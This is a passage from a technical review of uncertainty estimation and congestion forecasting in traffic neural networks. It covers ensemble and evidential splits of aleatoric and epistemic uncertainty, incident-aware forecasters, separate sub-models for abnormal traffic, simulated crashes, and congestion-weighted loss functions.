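The 15-network ensemble had an MAE of 5.76 km/h and an RMSE of 11.46 km/h in 2019. In 2022, its MAE was 4.96 km/h and its RMSE was 10.24 km/h. Li and colleagues split the predicted variance into an aleatoric part, the networks' average noise, and an epistemic part, the disagreement between networks. The aleatoric part was much larger at every forecasting step in both years.

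The paper shows this split only in graphs, but its accuracy figures allow a rough check, because averaging the networks' forecasts lowers the squared error by the variance among them. In 2019, one network alone had an RMSE of 11.77 km/h, and the averaged forecast had an RMSE of 11.46 km/h. If that network was typical, the variance was about 11.77² − 11.46² = 7, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 km/h and makes up about 5% of the networks' average squared error. The networks therefore disagreed very little, though their disagreement may not reflect everything they had failed to learn.

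The ensemble flagged only 11 test samples as out-of-distribution, all because of large-scale detector failures. It flagged no traffic patterns, even in 2022. In 2019, its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies well on average, but less well at longer horizons. The researchers did not check this separately for jams.

Two artificial datasets gave some evidence that the aleatoric estimates respond to randomness and the epistemic estimates to a lack of data. In the first, the researchers replaced every outcome with a random speed from a bell curve with a mean of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The ensemble estimated the aleatoric uncertainty at 9.92 km/h and the epistemic uncertainty at 0.07 km/h. For the second, they kept only the fifth of the training samples with the highest epistemic uncertainty, about 2,600, and trained a new ensemble. Epistemic uncertainty on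 the test sets then rose almost to the level of aleatoric uncertainty, so the ensemble can detect a severe lack of data. But the new training set was both smaller and more unusual than the old one, and the researchers did not train on a random 2,600 samples to separate the two effects. They also warn that the aleatoric estimates became unreliable in this test.

### Why two measures disagreed about 2022

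Li and colleagues also measured uncertainty with entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is:

*H*(*p*) = −∫ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) d*y*.

Let *p*ᵢ be the distribution that member *i* predicts and *p* the average of all the members' distributions. Then

*H*(*p*) = E[*H*(*p*ᵢ)] + E[KL(*p*ᵢ‖*p*)].

The members' average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's distribution and the pooled one, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

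Both approaches gave lower aleatoric uncertainty in 2022 than in 2019. For epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the members' means was only slightly lower in 2022, while the entropy-based estimate was clearly higher.

The variance measure compares only the members' means. If two members both predict a mean of 70 km/h, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 15, the variance of their means is zero even though their distributions differ. The entropy measure reflects this difference. It also has no units, whereas the variance of the means tends to be larger where speeds vary more. Li and colleagues therefore recommend variance for judging how much accuracy could still improve and entropy for judging how rare a traffic state is.

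The entropy measure is an imperfect measure of rarity because it depends on how large the disagreement is compared with the noise. Suppose two members predict bell curves centred on 68 and 72 km/h. The variance of their means is 4 (km/h)² however wide the curves are, but the entropy-based estimate is about 0.02 if each curve has a standard deviation of 10 km/h and about 0.07 if it is 5 km/h. Aleatoric uncertainty was lower in 2022, so the entropy measure could have risen that year even if the members disagreed no more than before, and some of the apparent unfamiliarity may reflect calmer traffic. Comparing samples from the two years with similar aleatoric uncertainty would help to settle this.

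*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the choice between variance and entropy can follow from the loss used to score forecasts. It defines uncertainty as the loss a forecaster expects after making the best available forecast. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is a logarithmic score for a whole predicted distribution. A traffic manager who needs a single predicted speed can therefore reasonably use variance, while one who needs the probability of every speed can use entropy.

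### Two possible futures near capacity

Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the ensemble predicted speeds of 50 to 60 km/h, lower where it predicted slower traffic, and lowest where it predicted free flow. Li and colleagues checked all 193 links and illustrated this upside-down U with three links near busy on-ramps.

The histogram network's forecasts for one link suggest why. A few minutes ahead, the forecast had a single narrow peak near the true speed. Further ahead, the peak widened and then split in two, one at a congested speed and the other at free flow. A Beta distribution with only one peak cannot reproduce this, so its mean falls between the two, at a speed that traffic seldom has.

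A simple example produces the same upside-down U. Suppose traffic will move at either 25 km/h in a jam or 85 km/h in free flow.

| Chance of a jam | Mean forecast (km/h) | Standard deviation (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 18 |
| 50% | 55 | 30 |
| 90% | 31 | 18 |

Traffic theory offers a reason for the two outcomes. The maximum flow a road can carry falls once a queue forms, which is called the capacity drop. Between free flow and congestion, traffic is unstable and soon moves to one or the other. Sudden braking or an aggressive lane change can determine which, but speeds and flows averaged over four minutes do not show such events. The same small disturbances start stop-and-go waves, which can travel many kilometres upstream.

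The forecast would have two peaks, one for a jam and one for free flow, whether the detector readings lacked the information needed to predict the outcome or contained a warning sign that the network had not learned. Li and colleagues trained only one histogram network, because the design needs separate parameters for each location and is much larger, so they could not check whether several would agree on the two peaks. The physical explanation makes missing information the more plausible cause, but the direct test would be to add records of individual vehicles and see whether one of the peaks shrinks.

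### Removing four-fifths of the data

In a follow-up, *Distil the Informative Essence of Loop Detector Data Set*, Li, Knoop and van Lint (2023) asked how much of a traffic record a forecaster needs. They used data at two-minute intervals from the clockwise carriageways around Amsterdam, covering 7:00 to 10:00 and 15:00 to 21:00. The forecaster uses the past 40 minutes of data to predict the next 30 minutes.

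Training 15 networks on several years of data would have been slow, so they used evidential learning, which estimates both kinds of uncertainty with one network in a single run. Amini and colleagues (2019) introduced the version for continuous quantities in *Deep Evidential Regression*. Besides a predicted speed, the network outputs three numbers, *ν*, *α* and *β*, which describe how uncertain it is about the mean and variance of the speed:

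aleatoric variance = *β* / (*α* − 1)

epistemic variance = *β* / (*ν*(*α* − 1)).

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by *ν*, so *ν* works here like a number of independent observations. With an aleatoric variance of 36, the epistemic variance is 9 when *ν* = 4 and 1 when *ν* = 36.

The weakness is that outcomes alone cannot determine *ν*. With *α* = 2, the values *β* = 8 and *ν* = 1 give an aleatoric variance of 8 and an epistemic variance of 8, while *β* = 12 and *ν* = 3 give 12 and 4. Both pairs predict the same distribution of speeds, with a total variance of 16, so no amount of speed data can distinguish them. The split therefore depends on an extra penalty in the training loss. In the Amsterdam study, this penalty lowers *ν* when errors are larger than the aleatoric estimate implies, and the researchers set its strength with a constant that they describe as adjusting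 the level of epistemic uncertainty.

On the 2022 test data, the network estimated aleatoric uncertainty at 6.01 km/h and epistemic uncertainty at 2.35 km/h. The total, 6.45 km/h, was close to the measured RMSE of 6.72 km/h, which supports the total but not its division into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analysed a broad class of evidential methods and concluded that their epistemic estimates can rank cases, but that the absolute values have no reliable meaning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and colleagues, 2022) noted that people were already recommending the method for medical and other safety-critical uses after only simple demonstrations.

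Ranking samples by epistemic uncertainty is enough for reducing a dataset. The researchers ranked all samples from 2018 and 2019 this way, removed those with the lowest uncertainty and retrained the network. They weighted errors at speeds below 60 km/h four times as heavily. The weighted error hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the samples, and then it rose sharply. The removed samples were mostly free flow and small, local jams, while the remaining 30% contained heavy congestion.

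They then ran the original network on data from 2020 and 2021 and kept only the samples above the same uncertainty threshold, which were 13.4% of the 2020 data and 16.1% of the 2021 data. The table compares networks trained on three sets and tested on 2022. Speeds are in km/h and flows in vehicles per lane per hour.

| Training set | Samples | Speed MAE | Speed RMSE | Flow RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
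| All of 2018–2019 | 34,215 | 3.01 | 6.99 | 171.6 |
| Unusual samples from 2018–2021 | 15,568 | 2.90 | 6.70 | 155.3 |
| All of 2018–2019 plus ordinary samples from 2020–2021 | 70,345 | 3.01 | 6.82 | 166.9 |

According to the paper's summary, more than 80% of the daytime data can be discarded, though the sample counts in the table imply about 79%. Training on the smallest set gave the best forecasts. Most of a traffic record therefore seems redundant for training, as one would expect when readings are taken two minutes apart and jams recur every working day.

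### Would more unusual jams help?

Li and colleagues conclude from both studies that forecasters need more kinds of data rather than more detector readings. The second study partly contradicts the claim that more data on rare congestion would help little. Its best training set contained about 5,300 unusual samples from 2020 and 2021. Since removing familiar samples had made little difference, these new samples probably account for most of the improvement. They lowered the speed RMSE by 0.29 km/h, while about 36,000 ordinary samples lowered it by 0.17 km/h, so the unusual samples reduced the error over ten times as much per sample.

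The gain was still modest, at 4% for speed and 10% for flow, and the researchers call the speed improvement marginal. They report one result per training set, without the variation between repeated runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But a large gain in unusual jams can have little effect on the overall average. If these jams account for 5% of the squared error, halving their contribution would reduce the overall RMSE by only about 1.3%. Neither study reports errors for unusual jams alone, where one would expect extra examples to help most.

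The first study selected periods around congestion, so "rare" there meant unusual jams as compared with ordinary ones. The study does not show that a forecaster trained mostly on free flow would have enough examples of congestion. A year of data from one busy network also does not show that a quieter network has enough jams to learn from. Li and colleagues say that others need to confirm their result on different scales and types of road.

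The study used only speed and flow as inputs, so the result also doesn't show how predictable jams would be with data on individual vehicles or with accident reports, which some other forecasters use.

Another concern is that the networks share a design, so their common limitations can lead them to make the same mistakes. One of the study's tests shows how this can affect the split. The researchers moved the most recent seven time steps of the input to the beginning and swapped the first 100 locations in the output with the rest. This rearrangement destroys no information, so a suitably designed network could in principle forecast as well as before. The Amsterdam networks could not, because their design allows only physically plausible links between places and times. Their errors and their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were large at every horizon.

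Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the design avoids learning false relationships, which is a benefit. But traffic had not become more random. The networks' estimates of randomness included errors caused by their inability to learn the new pattern, and they could also include errors from real congestion patterns that the design does not capture. This is less of a concern with the original data, because the design follows traffic theory and an ordinary graph network without the same constraints had similar errors. Even so, the aleatoric estimate is a limit for this kind of network, and a different forecaster with the same inputs might do better.

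### Can anyone separate chance from ignorance?

The Amsterdam conclusion relies on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which researchers dispute. The standard view comes largely from Kendall and Gal (2017), who trained image networks on different amounts of data in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* With more data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell while the aleatoric estimate stayed roughly constant, as the definitions require.

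In later experiments, reported in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on datasets of images, wines and brain signals, using seven amounts of data from 1% to 100% of each dataset. Aleatoric estimates generally rose as the data grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. Small datasets therefore made these networks understate randomness, whereas a forecaster biased towards common cases overstates it. When data are scarce, the aleatoric estimate could thus be too low or too high.

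The researchers also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which adds randomness without changing the inputs. Splitting the uncertainty by variance wrongly raised the epistemic estimate as well as the aleatoric one, while splitting it by entropy kept the epistemic estimate fairly steady. Deep ensembles with the entropy-based split gave some of the best results, and their epistemic estimates closely followed the amount of data. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) also found ensembles best at separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but found aleatoric estimates unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. These results support using the entropy measure to rank the Amsterdam samples by rarity, but give less reason to trust the size of the aleatoric estimate.

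Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested twelve methods on two image-classification datasets and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so the two seemed to measure much the same thing. De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation is not a failure if the true uncertainties also rise and fall together. This is a good objection for traffic, where unusual jams may be both unfamiliar and chaotic. Testing whether an estimate is wrong requires changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, as de Jong and colleagues did.

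Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes a learner that knows a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between possible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about how to classify errors caused by an overly simple model. Some call them aleatoric because more data would not remove them, and others call them epistemic because a better model would. Errors on the rearranged Amsterdam data are an example.

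Kirchhof and colleagues discuss an older argument that whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on what a modeller plans to reduce. If a road authority has only detector averages, the effect of sudden braking is random. If it installs cameras that record braking, a network can learn about that effect, though examples may be scarce. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, keeps the distinction but also says that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Li and colleagues agree with the critics on this point, since their Amsterdam study recommends new measurements.

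Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that two categories cannot cover everything researchers use them for. How much uncertainty new data can remove depends on the loss, the learning method and how people collect the data. The usual entropy-based figure is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They tested this estimate with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, on very simple models for which they could calculate the right answer. It could be far off with few observations and improved with more. This is a problem for rare regimes, where the estimate matters most and has the fewest examples behind it. They accept that it can help researchers choose which data to collect next, which is close to how the second Amsterdam study used its ranking.

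In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that ignorance can persist no matter how much data of the same kind one adds. In his example, all training data come from a region where outcomes are coin flips, while in another region a hidden fact completely determines the outcome. No amount of data from the first region helps identify that fact, though a single observation from the second is enough. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

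He also considers what happens if a small share *η* of the data comes from the second region, whose outcomes may now be noisy. On average, *n* samples then include *nη* useful ones. If this number is at most one half, at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains. For a type of crash that appears in one sample in 100,000, the 12,964 Amsterdam training samples would contain 0.13 examples on average. Adding another ordinary year of data would barely help, but deliberately collecting data on such crashes might help a great deal. The Amsterdam advice against more detector data is therefore more convincing for routine collection than for a targeted search.

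Young's results on ensembles also weaken the argument from low disagreement between networks. He shows that, depending on how the networks were trained, disagreement can fall to zero while real ignorance remains, or can merely reflect the size of the random starting values. His proofs assume idealised training, so they do not show that the Amsterdam estimate is wrong. But they do mean that retraining on more data and measuring the errors gives stronger evidence than the estimate. In that test, adding more unusual jams reduced the errors slightly on average.

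### Vehicle paths at unfamiliar speeds

*Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), also from Delft, found a much clearer knowledge gap in predictions for individual vehicles. The researchers used drone recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes. From one second of a vehicle's movement, their networks predicted a map of probabilities for its position three seconds later. The researchers trained the networks on 47,584 cases from 12 locations and estimated epistemic uncertainty with the entropy measure and an ensemble of seven networks.

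About 30% of the 22,644 test cases came from new locations, including places where a road divides. The training data contained no such places and few vehicles travelling faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h). Epistemic uncertainty rose with speed, with a correlation of 0.71 at the new locations but only 0.25 and 0.29 in the two datasets from familiar locations. The uncertainty estimates were highest for vehicles above 20 m/s (72 km/h), and many of the most unfamiliar cases were vehicles approaching a fork at high speed.

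The errors also rose at new locations. At familiar locations, none of the network's six suggested positions was close enough to the true one in 1.96% of cases. At new locations, this happened in 6.86% of cases, and in 10.31% when the network was trained without a term that discouraged it from relying on accidental links between road layout and surrounding traffic. Better assumptions about driving therefore closed some of the gap without new data.

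Road layout and speed changed together in this test, so their effects cannot be fully separated. The researchers argue that speed was the main obstacle, because epistemic uncertainty stayed low for slow vehicles even at the new locations, where surrounding traffic largely determined their movements. Fast drivers keep longer distances and decide earlier, and a network trained mostly on slow traffic has few examples of this behavior to learn from.

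Some of the uncertainty was like that in Amsterdam, where more data of the same type would not reduce it. At a junction, the network sometimes gave two likely positions, one for turning and one for going straight on, because the drone recordings did not show turn signals. On fast approaches to a fork, however, the networks disagreed with one another and some of their predictions were off the road. They could learn what drivers do there from recordings of similar approaches. The Amsterdam tests contained no comparable change from the training data, since they covered the same roads and, apart from the detector failures, much the same range of traffic.

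## Forecasting traffic after accidents: incident records and separate sub-models

The Amsterdam studies suggest that congestion is only partly predictable from speed and flow readings alone, so accident records are an obvious addition. These records should help mainly with non-recurrent congestion, which follows irregular events such as accidents, road closures and storms. Recurrent congestion follows the daily and weekly cycle, so a network can learn it from past readings. The two often overlap, as when a crash in the evening peak lengthens a jam that would have formed anyway.

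In *CASTANET*, Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues (2026) counted only accidents as incidents and found them in 0.01% of their Tokyo samples. The data cover 2,032 road segments from May to November 2022. If a sample is one segment in one five-minute interval, there are about 12,500 incident samples, which is not a small number even though accidents are extremely rare relative to ordinary traffic.

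Most congestion in these data is recurrent, so a forecaster that always predicts the historical average queue length has an RMSE of 47.8 metres, not much worse than the 41.8 metres of Kitahara and colleagues' network. On segments where an accident has just occurred, the RMSEs are 206 and 160 metres, respectively. Such cases are so rare that doubling the network's errors on them would raise its overall RMSE by only about 0.2%.

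### Place, time and type as inputs

*How do urban incidents affect traffic speed?* (2019) was an early attempt to use incident records. Because not every incident disrupts traffic, it singled out "critical" incidents, which strongly affected at least one traffic flow. Newer networks take all the incidents as input and learn how much each one matters.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, used 2023 records from three Californian counties to forecast traffic flow over the next hour. Their network receives three kinds of information about each incident:

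- Place: for every detector, how close the incident is in a straight line, how close it is by road, and whether it lies upstream or downstream.
- Time: the five-minute window in which it occurred. The network uses only incidents from the latest window, on the assumption that recent readings already reflect older ones.
- Type: one of six categories, such as accident, breakdown or weather, and one of 30 finer descriptions.

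One module compares each detector's current traffic with the incidents connected to it by road and adds a weighted mix of their features to the network's description of that detector. A second module adds an effect that fades over time. For a forecast τ steps ahead, it multiplies the incident's initial effect by

ω = exp(−τ² / 2σ²).

Fan and colleagues set σ to 1, so with five-minute steps the factor is 0.61 after five minutes, 0.14 after ten and 0.01 after fifteen. *Time delay estimation of traffic congestion propagation due to accidents* (2021) analysed 3,197 accidents in Seoul and found that the effect took about nine minutes on average to reach adjoining roads, although 31% of those roads showed no significant effect. The added term has therefore mostly faded by the time a typical queue reaches the next road. The second module still helps, since removing it raised the MAE in Alameda County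 from 12.69 to 13.23, but perhaps not because it describes how disruption fades.

The full network beat the best of 12 existing methods by about 5% in each county. Its MAE was 12.69 against 13.45 in Alameda, 13.43 against 14.09 in Contra Costa and 13.13 against 13.82 in Orange. Part of that lead may come simply from having incident data. When Fan and colleagues gave incident features to two of the rival networks in Alameda, the better one had an MAE of 13.52 after accidents, against 13.22 for their own network. That gap was 2%, compared with 9% for weather incidents. Fan and colleagues report no separate score for ordinary traffic, and their averages include detectors far from any incident, which probably dilutes the gains near the scene.

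Wang, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, do report accidents separately. They built a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input when interpreting the others. It first spreads accident and road-closure indicators along the road network, so that neighbouring links receive them too. The result then controls the transformer's layer normalisation, which turns a signal *x* into

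γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signals. Normally γ and β stay fixed after training, but here they depend on conditions around each link, so a nearby accident can amplify or shift the signals there.

The Tokyo data cover 1,843 expressway links over three months of 2021. The California data cover 716 detectors in San Diego and 2,352 in the Bay Area throughout 2019. The table shows the MAE of networks trained with and without accident records. The errors are for speed in Tokyo and flow in California, so they are comparable only within a row.

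| | Normal, without records | Normal, with records | Accident, without records | Accident, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6.39 | 6.37 | 10.97 | 8.98 |
| San Diego | 16.81 | 16.75 | 23.27 | 22.36 |
| Bay Area | 19.87 | 19.82 | 28.17 | 26.95 |

Accident records hardly changed the forecasts in normal traffic. After accidents, the records cut the error by 18% in Tokyo but by only about 4% in California. This may be because the Californian forecasts run three hours ahead, by which time many accidents will have cleared, while the Tokyo forecasts stop at one hour. The records also come from different sources, which could explain the gap too, and the study does not separate the two explanations. In Tokyo, records of closures and lane restrictions also cut the error during restrictions, from 10.64 to 9.18.

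Wang and colleagues also gave incident data to all their baselines. Their transformer had the lowest overall MAE in all three places. In Tokyo, for example, its MAE was 6.37, against 6.49 for the best baseline. But they give no accident-only figures for the baselines, so the large Tokyo gain shows that the records help but doesn't show that this design is superior.

### An accident as an intervention

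Accidents are more common in some traffic conditions than in others. A network that receives an accident indicator may therefore attribute congestion to the accident even if the congestion would have formed anyway. Kitahara and colleagues address this with a method for estimating the effects of medical treatments. The accident corresponds to the treatment, the queue over the next hour to the outcome, and the recent traffic to the patient's condition before treatment.

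The network's encoder condenses the past hour of traffic, earlier incidents and the road layout into a summary. A classifier uses this summary to estimate the probability that an accident is happening now, and training penalises the encoder when that estimate is far from 50%. A decoder then combines the summary with the accident indicator to forecast the queue. Because the summary should contain little information about whether an accident is present, the decoder has to learn the accident's effect from the indicator. Setting the indicator to zero gives a forecast of the queue without the accident.

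Kitahara and colleagues compared the network with 11 baselines given the same indicators. The network's overall RMSE was 41.8 metres, against 43.6 for the best baseline. At accidents it was 160 metres against 179, and at accidents with queues in the longest 5% it was 270 against 316. A version that instead gave the rare accident samples much more weight in training did worse, with an RMSE of 193 metres at accidents.

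These figures are averages over five datasets that all start in May and last between three and seven months. The network's RMSE at accidents had a standard deviation of 26 metres across the five, which is more than its lead of 18 metres. The lead could still be consistent, because every network was tested on the same periods and some periods were probably harder for all of them. The paper does not report the lead within each dataset, which would show whether it was consistent.

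The estimate of the accident's effect is harder to check than the forecast, because nobody can observe the same road at the same moment without the accident. The estimate also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both accidents and later congestion, but rain influences both and the network has no weather data. The paper shows two accidents for which the forecast was more accurate with the indicator on than off, but this only confirms that the indicator helps the forecast.

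Late records could also distort the estimate. If the control centre registers a crash ten minutes after it happens, the history already contains the slowdown, and the encoder may discard part of the accident's own effect. A separate network, given only the traffic and incident history, ranked accident samples above other samples 84% of the time. Kitahara and colleagues take this as a sign that they can estimate the chance of an accident well, but if records were late, part of that result could come from slowdowns the crashes had already caused.

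### Late and missing reports

Recorded accident times are often inaccurate. *Deep Representation of Imbalanced Spatio-temporal Traffic Flow Data for Traffic Accident Detection* (2021) compared accident records with detector readings and found some times wrong by tens of minutes. *Practitioner-Centric Approach for Early Incident Detection Using Crowdsourced Data for Emergency Services* (2021) concludes that the true time of an incident is impossible to recover in practice, because someone has to call for help and then estimate when it happened. *Know Unreported Roadway Incidents in Real-time* (2024) allows for late reporting by starting its incident labels 15 minutes before the reported time. This captures more early signs of incidents but also labels some ordinary traffic as abnormal.

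A forecaster tested on archived records may have an advantage it would lack in live use. Fan and colleagues matched each incident to the time window in which it occurred, not the one in which a control centre heard of it. In live use, a report that arrived ten minutes late would miss its window, and the network would have to ignore it or treat the incident as new. None of the three studies tested delayed or missing reports, although replaying the records by time of receipt would be a simple check.

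Unreported crashes also affect training. The network trains on a sudden jam with the accident indicator set to zero, so it learns a weaker link between accidents and jams. In live use, a network that relies on accident records might do even worse when they are missing than the Tokyo version that Wang and colleagues trained without any.

Reports from drivers could help. Crash reports on the navigation app Waze arrived on average 2 minutes 41 seconds before those received by the California Highway Patrol, according to UCLA. In Iowa, *Evaluating the Reliability, Coverage, and Added Value of Crowdsourced Traffic Incident Reports* found that Waze covered only 43.2% of the crashes and congestion in the state's traffic management records.

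### A separate sub-model for abnormal traffic

A forecaster can avoid depending on reports by detecting abnormal traffic from the readings. Han, Abdel-Aty and Joo (2026), in *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data*, did this for arterial roads, the main urban roads between motorways and local streets. They used location data from the 2–4% of vehicles that transmit it, covering 1,050 road links in two Florida counties. Their neural network forecasts the average delay and queue length on each link over the next hour, in 15-minute steps. They trained it on 32 days of data and tested it on 11.

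They label a link abnormal if its delay or queue is at least

*m* + 2 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where *m* is the link's median at the same time on the same weekday, and MAD is the median distance from *m*. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. Suppose the delays on five Wednesdays at 8:00 were 20, 22, 24, 25 and 60 seconds. The median is 24 and the MAD is 2, so the threshold is about 30 seconds and the 60-second delay counts as abnormal. A threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations would be 60.2 seconds, because the extreme value inflates both, and the rule would miss it.

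The rule labelled 2.6% of the test samples abnormal for delay and 4.5% for queues. But it would label 2.3% of samples abnormal even if delays only varied randomly in a bell curve around the median. The threshold is also imprecise, because each link has only about six observations for a given time and weekday. Many "abnormal" samples may therefore be ordinary fluctuations rather than the results of crashes.

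The label for the latest 15 minutes determines which of two sub-models, or "experts", forecasts the next hour. Both have the same design and combine recent readings with historical averages for the hour to be forecast. Han and colleagues compared the full network with one version that used only real-time data and another that added history but kept a single model. The table gives the MAE, and its first row shows the lowest error among ten baselines in each column.

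| | Delay, normal (s) | Delay, abnormal (s) | Queue, normal (m) | Queue, abnormal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 4.22 | 11.50 | 5.48 | 14.12 |
| Real-time data only | 4.18 | 11.40 | 5.47 | 14.18 |
| History added | 3.74 | 11.83 | 5.35 | 14.06 |
| Abnormal expert added | 3.33 | 10.75 | 4.44 | 12.40 |

Adding historical data cut the delay error by 10% in normal traffic but raised it by 4% in abnormal traffic, where last week's delays predict current delays poorly. For abnormal queues, it barely changed the MAE and raised the RMSE from 37.8 to 39.6 metres. When the network had two experts, the normal expert learned to give more weight to historical data and the abnormal expert to recent readings.

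Adding the abnormal expert reduced all four errors, but separating the two kinds of traffic may not be the only reason. The change also doubled the number of sub-models and gave abnormal errors more than half the weight in training. Delay error fell by 11% in normal traffic and 9% in abnormal traffic, even though normal traffic already had plenty of examples. Comparing the model with a single network twice the size, or with two experts given randomly assigned samples, would show how much of the gain comes from the separation.

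### Little data and wrong labels

The abnormal expert has far fewer examples than the normal one. If the share of abnormal samples was similar in training, it had about 56,000 for delay, but these come from only 32 days and many must belong to the same disruptions. Han and colleagues tested the effect of having more examples by varying the rule's multiplier, originally 2, between 1 and 3. A lower multiplier labels more samples abnormal, including milder ones. The abnormal expert's delay error fell from 11.28 seconds with a multiplier of 3 to 10.75 with 2 and 10.22 with 1. This suggests that it had too little data and that training on mild disruptions helped it forecast severe ones. But the RMSE hardly changed, and queue forecasts were best with a multiplier of 2, so the evidence is mixed.

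Data were also too scarce to assess the worst conditions. American engineers grade delay from A to F, and Han and colleagues had to merge A with B and E with F because they had too few samples. Merging E with F hides any difference between the two most congested grades. The researchers also left out 8–10 October 2024, when a hurricane affected the area and many readings were missing.

Wrong labels are another risk. A crash just after 8:00 may not raise the average delay enough to trigger the rule until the interval ending at 8:15 or 8:30. Until then, the normal expert makes the forecast, relying on history even though the crash has changed conditions. The rule also has only an upper threshold, so it would label unusually empty roads normal. Even a correctly labelled disruption can be forecast badly if the abnormal expert has learned only from milder ones. In one illustration, the full network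 followed the rise in delay after a crash on 31 May, while the other two versions missed it. This is encouraging, but the study does not report how often labels were wrong or how large the forecast errors were in those cases.

### Simulated crashes

Simulation can supply crashes that the records lack. Kinchen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control*, simulated part of Broadway in New York and created collisions by stopping vehicles at chosen points. They then trained networks to locate the collisions and to forecast travel times and emissions. The forecasts reproduced where congestion spread but sometimes got the size of the peaks wrong. The training and test data came from separate runs of the same simulator, which used the same streets, demand and collision rules. The test therefore shows that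 the networks can handle random variation between runs, but it does not show whether they would work on the real Broadway.

In *QTIP*, Peled, Kamalakar and colleagues (2020) proposed running the simulations after a crash. They argue that nobody could simulate every combination of location, weather, blocked lanes and traffic demand in advance. In their system, a distress signal from a crashed vehicle starts 100 simulations that cover the unknown details, such as the level of demand. The system then fits a new forecaster to the results, all within about a minute if the simulations run in parallel.

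They matched their simulator to the Hillerød Motorway near Copenhagen, using measurements from 7:00 to 8:00 on five weekdays. The average simulated trip took 8.23 minutes, close to the measured 8.6. The system improved forecasts in the first minutes after a crash, but the crashes were simulated too. Matching ordinary traffic also does not show that simulated drivers react to a blocked lane as real ones do. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) notes that researchers designed the standard driver models to reproduce traffic flow, and that these models are not very realistic when vehicles nearly collide.

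Training one network on real data, one on simulated data and one on both, then testing all three on real roads, would show whether learning from simulations transfers to real traffic. *WorkIng* (2026) did this for a related task, planning a vehicle's path through highway roadworks. Networks trained only on simulated data missed the real path by 7–9 metres, about ten times as much as those trained with real data. However, adding simulated data to real data reduced the path error by 7–15% and the collision rate by 18–45%. Simulated crashes might likewise help supplement real ones, though forecasting traffic is a different problem from planning a vehicle's path. The stretch of the Hillerød Motorway that Peled and colleagues simulated had 220 recorded accidents in five years, which could have provided a first test on real crashes.

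## Loss functions that give congestion more weight

Changing the loss function is easier than collecting or simulating more congestion, because the data stay the same and errors in congestion just count for more. *A Comparative Study of Loss Functions* (Xie and Mallick, 2023) tested ten loss settings on two graph neural networks, GraphWaveNet and D2STGNN. Some settings reduced errors around abrupt speed changes, but most of the improvement came from squaring the errors, and the settings with larger gains made forecasts worse overall.

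They used two standard datasets of speeds in miles per hour (mph). METR-LA covers four months at 207 detectors in Los Angeles, and PEMS-BAY covers six months at 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is less congested. The networks forecast speeds up to an hour ahead in five-minute steps.

### How the losses treat small and large errors

Most traffic networks of this kind train on absolute error, which usually gives the best average accuracy. MAE-Focal loss multiplies each absolute error *e* by a factor that grows with the error:

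MAE-Focal loss = *e* × *S*(*βe*)^*γ*, where *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

Xie and Mallick set *β* to 0.2 and *γ* to 1, so the factor rises from 0.5 for tiny errors towards 1 for large ones. Gumbel loss starts from the squared error and shrinks it when the error is small:

Gumbel loss = *e*² × (1 − exp(−*e*²))^*γ*, with *γ* = 1.1.

The table compares both losses with MAE and mean squared error (MSE) for errors of 1 and 20 mph. The slope is how fast the loss grows with the error, and it determines how strongly an example influences training.

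| | Loss at 1 mph | Loss at 20 mph | Slope at 1 mph | Slope at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| MAE-Focal | 0.55 | 19.6 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| MSE | 1 | 400 | 2 | 40 |
| Gumbel | 0.60 | 400 | 1.98 | 40 |

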